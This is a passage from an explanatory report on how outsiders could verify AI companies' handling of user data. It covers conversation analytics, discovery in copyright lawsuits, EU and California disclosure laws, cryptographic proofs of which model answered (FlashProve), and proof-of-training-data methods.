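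OpenAI and Anthropic both have tools for such analysis. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on OpenAI's plan for academic researchers. They used software to sort the messages by task, so they did not have to read each one. In Anthropic's tool, Anthropic Insights, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each, such as "what task is the user working on?" The tool then groups similar answers.

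These projects were not designed to find research ideas, and broad categories protect the people in them. Liao and colleagues compared seven scientific fields and three age groups. Splitting the scientists by both field and age would have produced 21 groups averaging 87 people each. A finding that physicists in their thirties often ask for help with code does not reveal what any one of them is working on.

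Specialists are harder to keep anonymous. Suppose a company asked its tool which unsolved problems mathematicians were working on, and the answer included a group of six conversations about forced blowup in the Euler equations. Even without names, the company would learn that somebody was making a serious attempt, and anyone who knew the field could guess who it was. A rule that suppressed groups smaller than, say, 50 people would prevent this, but it would have to count people rather than conversations, because two mathematicians can hold hundreds of conversations in a year.

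There is no evidence that either company learned of the mathematicians' or biologists' work in this way. OpenAI says it heard a rumour, which would explain its knowledge without any usage data. But a scientist who wants protection against such analysis would need to check whether the contract covers de-identified and aggregated data, since a clause about training alone will not be enough.

### What could settle such a dispute

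The best evidence would be the company's records of how it prepared its training data. Searching the finished data for Mestre's drafts would help, but finding nothing would not prove that they went unused. A company might have a model rewrite conversations, extract problems from them, or use them to decide which kinds of answer to reward. A draft could then have influenced the trained model even if none of its sentences appeared in the data. Willison complains that companies do not explain what they mean by using data to improve their models, and the phrase is broad enough to include all of these uses.

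An investigator would therefore have to start with the scientist's account and trace its conversations forward. The records would need to show the account's settings on each date, every program that read the conversations, and the training runs that used the results. If no such program had read them, the company could reasonably say it had not trained on them. An outside evaluator could publish that answer without giving away secrets.

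Access records could show whether an employee or an agent had opened the conversations. The 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged while solving the Navier–Stokes problem might also show the decisive idea developing out of failed attempts, which would support OpenAI's account. If the idea had appeared suddenly and complete, that would be less reassuring, but the model could have learned it from a published paper.

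Scientists can check whether published results share mistakes, odd notation or arbitrary constants. Two teams that solve the same problem independently should agree about what is true, but they are unlikely to have these details in common. Scientists can also plant a random marker in a draft for the same reason, though a model is unlikely to memorise a marker that appears in only a few documents.

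Dated drafts and computer files can prove what a scientist knew at a certain time. Howarth's article advises keeping them outside the AI company's platform. They could establish that the Copenhagen team saw the repeats first, but not whether Anthropic had used the team's work.

In principle, a company could retrain the model without the disputed conversations and see whether it still solved the problem, but nobody is likely to pay for this. Even if someone did, a single failure would prove little, because agents that sample their words at random might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

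### What lawsuits revealed about pirated books

In the United States, a party to a lawsuit can ask a court to order a company to produce its records, through a process called discovery. Buckmaster and Mestre cannot order a company to do this. Authors who sued Anthropic learned far more through discovery than they could have by questioning Claude.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors accused Anthropic of copying their books without permission. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling described how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online collections, including Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup held that training on the authors' books was fair use, which American copyright law allows, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent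 library was not. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, so no jury examined the remaining claims.

A later, separate lawsuit by the author Daniel Gilbert revealed more about what Anthropic did with the books. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) summarises the reply Anthropic filed in August 2026. Anthropic admitted that the collections it downloaded contained at least part of Gilbert's book. It said it had used LibGen and PiLiMi books in research training runs from 2021 until late 2022. In October 2022 it stopped a run, removed the books and started again, at a cost of about $5 million. The new run produced the first Claude, and Anthropic says it has never released a model trained on text from LibGen.

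These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and no court has confirmed them. Anthropic also disputes Alsup's view that it kept the books as a general library, and has asked the court to declare that it did not infringe Gilbert's copyright. But the filing suggests that Anthropic could tell, even in 2022, which collections had gone into a particular training run. If it still keeps such records, it should be able to answer a question like Mestre's.

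The filing also shows how an outside test could mislead. Anthropic says it later bought a printed copy of Gilbert's book for training, so a page recited by Claude might have come from that copy and would not be evidence of piracy. Anthropic also says it still uses the LibGen text in a filter that blocks answers matching existing works, so the filter might be the reason if Claude failed to recite a page. One paragraph of the filing addresses both possibilities, which a tester who saw only Claude's answers could not distinguish.

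### OpenAI's data and conversation logs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles. During discovery, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on computers that OpenAI controlled, so that the data never left the company. This resembles the secure rooms that some researchers propose for outside evaluators. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the results of the search, after the newspaper's side had put in more than 150 hours of work. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, but they had to repeat much of the search.

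The newspaper also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles for ordinary users. Training data cannot show this, so in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were unrelated to the case, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

These orders show that a court can make a company hand over records it would never publish, but those records may include scientists' unpublished research. In May 2025 Wang had also ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to erase. A researcher who deleted a draft from a personal account that summer therefore could not be sure it was gone. The order did not apply to enterprise customers, and OpenAI's duty to keep the conversations ended in September 2025.

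Discovery has other limits. Courts usually keep the most sensitive material confidential, so the public may learn only what appears in a ruling or a filing. The parties can also settle before the most interesting questions come up. A scientist also needs a legal claim first. Buckmaster and Mestre were worried about the idea in a draft, but copyright protects only the wording.

### Disclosure laws

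Some laws require companies to describe their training data even if no one has sued them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Developers must name large public datasets and list the websites from which they took the most text. They must also say whether they used licensed data, text written by other models, or conversations with users.

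OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, has the same title as the Commission's template. It shows that OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, but not whether it trained on any particular one. Even an honest summary can't show whether a company used a specific document if it describes the data only by category.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026. It can demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

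California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI that Californians can use must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, roughly how many items the datasets contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law sets no penalty and creates no body to check the summaries. To enforce it, California's attorney general would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices.

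Neither law would have settled the Navier–Stokes dispute, because OpenAI solved the problem with an internal model that it had not released. The European duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and the Californian duty begins when the public can use it.

Disclosure laws still leave much to companies' choice, and companies differ widely in how much they disclose. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The index rewards companies for publishing information but does not check whether it is true. A high-scoring company's training claims are therefore easier to examine, but the score does not confirm them.

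The US Federal Trade Commission has stronger powers, because it can demand documents and act against companies that deceive consumers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. If a company trained on conversations it had promised to exclude, that could count as deception. The agency could then compel the company to hand over data records that scientists have no right to see.

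## Proving which model answered and how it was trained without revealing it

Courts and inspectors check a company's claims by looking at its secrets. Cryptography lets a company prove a single fact about a secret file to anyone without revealing the file. This now works for proving which model gave an answer, even with large models, though it takes a lot of computation. The best methods for proving how a model was trained still require someone to look at the data.

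### Commitments

A commitment is a short code that binds someone to the contents of a file without revealing them. It is usually made with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a code.

An economist who predicts in January that inflation will pass 3% could save the prediction in a secret file and publish only the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. When the economist releases the file in December, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the prediction has not changed. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise a rival could discover the prediction early by hashing every plausible one until a hash matched.

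A company could publish a code for a model's weights in the same way. Outsiders could do little with the code because they don't have the weights, but an evaluator working inside the company could recompute it a year later and confirm that a snapshot was still the same file. To show that its servers were using that file, the company would need a proof about the calculation itself.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

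A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example. A program adds two private numbers and publishes the total. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and gets a proof that it ran correctly and the total was 5. Readers can check the proof but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

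The checker doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation either. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating this by the ordinary method takes a billion small multiplications. Instead, the checker can pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and test whether:

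A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only three million multiplications. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the company had to commit to C before it knew r.

This shortcut keeps nothing secret, because the checker sees all three matrices. In a zero-knowledge system, the company first commits to the numbers and then answers random questions about them without revealing anything else. To avoid a live exchange with the checker, the company derives the questions from a hash of its commitments, and it cannot control the hash's output. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

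### FlashProve

For a language model, the company has to prove this statement:

there are weights W such that commitment(W) = F and model(W, x) = y

Everyone can see the published code F, the input x and the output y, but only the company knows W.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces such proofs. Anthropic and its academic collaborators tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these costs:

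| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor |
| Downloading | 6.5 megabytes once, then about 19 megabytes for each 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes FlashProve's speed to several design choices. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the amount of proving work depends on that smaller number. FlashProve also waits until the answer is finished, so it can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. At the speed Anthropic measured for single requests, a full-length proof takes about a minute. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve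 can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

Proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as producing it. A company is therefore unlikely to prove every answer, but a researcher could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a model has labelled 50,000 short articles, and a cheaper model secretly supplied 1% of the labels. A random sample of 300 labels has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one from the cheaper model. Producing 300 full-length proofs would take one H100 about 47 minutes.

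FlashProve's most awkward limit for scientists is that it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words. That is too short for many newspaper articles and for the long hidden reasoning of current models.

Users also have to trust the checking software. Claude helped build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security properties in Lean. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly, so people still have to compare them by hand. The prover, the program that produces the proofs, has not been formally verified. That should worry the company more than its users, because a sound checker would reject a faulty proof, but a faulty prover might leak information about the weights.

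Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". It is a prototype tested on another company's public model, not yet a service for Claude users.

### What a proof about an answer establishes

A proof of this kind shows where an answer came from, but not whether it is true. If OpenAI had attached proofs to GPT-5's answers in AA-Omniscience, the 49% that were wrong would also have passed the check.

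The published code also doesn't show that the weights are any good. A company could commit to a quantized version of its model from the start, and every later proof would still be valid. But the code gives outsiders a fixed point of comparison, which the statistical tests described earlier often lack. If an evaluator and a customer both receive proofs for the same code, they have used the same weights.

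*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies prove their benchmark results without revealing the model. Each proof would include a hash of the model's weights, a code that identifies the model tested. This would have helped with some of the disputed test scores. If Meta had done this for its Chatbot Arena entry, anyone could have seen that the hash did not match the model it released. But a company could still try 20 versions and prove the score of the best one, or prove an excellent score on questions it had trained on.

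The proof also covers only the input that went into the model. If the company adds a secret system prompt, x includes that prompt as well as what the user typed, so the company would have to commit to the prompt too. It would have to do something similar for filters and routers. FlashProve would therefore be less useful to a psychologist studying the opinions in a product's answers than to a political scientist who controls the whole prompt.

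### Cheaper checks and secure hardware

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model. Several groups had nonetheless built systems for it. For example, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converted a DeepSeek model into a form that allows such proofs while keeping its parameters hidden.

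Speeds from different systems are hard to compare. Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. As of 12 August 2026, outsiders could not rerun that test, and Attestable had not said which proof system it used. FlashProve's code is public, so its figures deserve more confidence.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof but takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The company commits to a record of the calculation and then reveals randomly chosen parts of it. This check is likely to catch a company that swaps the entire model, but it could easily miss a change confined to a few steps.

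Someone who has the weights can also rerun a request and compare the results. Rerunning the same request on the same model can produce different text, so *TOPLOC* compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity that tolerate small rounding differences. In its tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. For a closed model, only the company or an evaluator inside it could rerun the request.

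Secure hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signed statement from the processor. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts a program, it hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with the key. A user can verify the signature and compare the hash with the expected one, which is called attestation. The chip runs the model almost as usual, so this takes far less computation than a zkSNARK.

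Companies can buy this technology today, but the user has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. According to noze, the H100's vendor does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. That gap is acceptable if the worry is a hacker on the internet, but more serious if it is the AI company itself, which may have the machines in its own building.

### Proof-of-training-data

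*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder problem of showing what data produced a set of weights. The company shows the data, weights and code to a verifier it trusts to keep them secret, rather than using a zero-knowledge proof, and the verifier tests whether the company's account of the training is true.

The company has to keep a transcript of the training run, which contains:

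- the training data and the order in which the model saw it;
- the code and settings;
- checkpoints, saved after each segment of the data.

A dishonest company might look for an innocent dataset that would lead to the same weights, for example by choosing starting weights already close to the final ones. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the starting weights and the order of the data depend on a number calculated from the dataset:

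seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), random number )

Here H is a hash function and d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of data. Changing one character in one document gives a new seed, which gives a completely different starting point and order. The company therefore cannot adjust the data afterwards to fit the weights it already has.

The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint remembers the data that supposedly came just before it. Choi and colleagues measure this as:

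memorisation of d = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

The loss is lower when the model predicts a text better. Researchers found that memorisation is usually highest immediately after the model trains on a text and then fades. A verifier who samples 1% of the data can check whether memorisation peaks in the right places, using about 1.3% of the compute of the original training.

If a segment looks suspicious, the verifier loads the checkpoint before it, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Even a faithful rerun never produces exactly the same weights, because of hardware differences, so the verifier allows a discrepancy that is small relative to how much the weights changed over the segment. Rerunning takes a lot of computation and requires similar hardware, so the verifier can rerun only a few segments.

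Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of false transcript, mostly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

| What the company does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Presents the start of one run and the end of another as a single run | The weights jump at the join, and the model's memory of earlier data stops there |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints have not memorised the data listed for them |
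| Skips some of the data it claims to have used | The model has memorised too little of that data |
| Adds a lot of unlisted data to one segment | The weights move unusually far, and a rerun ends somewhere else |
| Adds a modest amount of unlisted data to a few segments | Nothing reliable |

The last row matters most to a researcher with an unpublished draft. Each segment in the GPT-2 experiment held about 490 million tokens. In one test, rerunning a segment exposed added data that made up 5% of it, or about 25 million tokens. That is nearly 2,000 times the size of a historian's 10,000-word chapter. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, because it does not address such small additions.

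The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance, and current models undergo a great deal of it. The memorisation effect became clearer in larger models, but the largest that Choi and colleagues tested had one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They present their tests as an opening proposal and do not claim that the tests are provably secure.

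### Proving that nothing else went in

A verifier can confirm that a company used a listed dataset by testing samples from it. To confirm that the company used no other data, the verifier would have to test unlisted texts, which it may never have seen.

A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would solve this in principle. The company would commit to a dataset and prove that training on it, and on nothing else, produced the weights. It could then prove that the dataset did not contain a given document. For example, if the committed list of hashes is sorted and the document's hash is 482, the company need only show that 479 and 490 are neighbours. But existing zero-knowledge systems handle answers or light fine-tuning, not the pretraining of a leading model. A 72-fold overhead, tolerable for 300 answers, would be infeasible for a training run that already occupies a data centre for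 weeks.

Another approach is to account for the computing a company does. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes equipment that would record what a data centre's chips compute, distinguish running a model from training one, and repeat some of the calculations on trusted machines. If the records accounted for nearly all of the chips' time, little would be left for an undisclosed training run. The records would be much less useful for detecting a few extra documents in a training run the company had declared.

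Suppose OpenAI wanted to prove that it had not trained on the Codex sessions in the Navier–Stokes dispute. It would have to:

1. commit to all the data from every stage of training, including reinforcement learning;
2. prove that the weights came from that data alone;
3. show that the data contained none of the sessions, either word for word or rewritten;
4. do the same for any earlier model that wrote part of the training text.

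No company can do the second step for a leading model today. The third step would be difficult even with a perfect list of hashes, because rewording a single sentence changes the hash. A verifier could search for paraphrases, but would need to see the data and judge what counts as a paraphrase.

Proving that a company never kept a conversation is probably easier than proving that it kept the conversation but did not train on it. Some providers already offer "zero data retention". Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, objects that this is only a stated policy and users have no evidence that the software follows it. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention, and OpenRouter withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 services.

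Secure hardware could supply some of the missing evidence by attesting that a server runs software that deletes each conversation. Anthropic has published a report with Pattern Labs on a related idea, in which customers' data is readable only on servers verified as trustworthy, but Anthropic presents this as research. Attestation would also have to cover every machine that handles the unencrypted text, including those that run filters and keep logs.

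In the meantime, companies could start each training run by publishing a hash of their list of datasets, their processing code and the privacy settings of the accounts whose data they used. This would cost almost nothing and would not reveal the records. It would not prove that the records were complete, but in a later dispute, a court or an outside evaluator could use the hash to confirm that the company had not altered them since.
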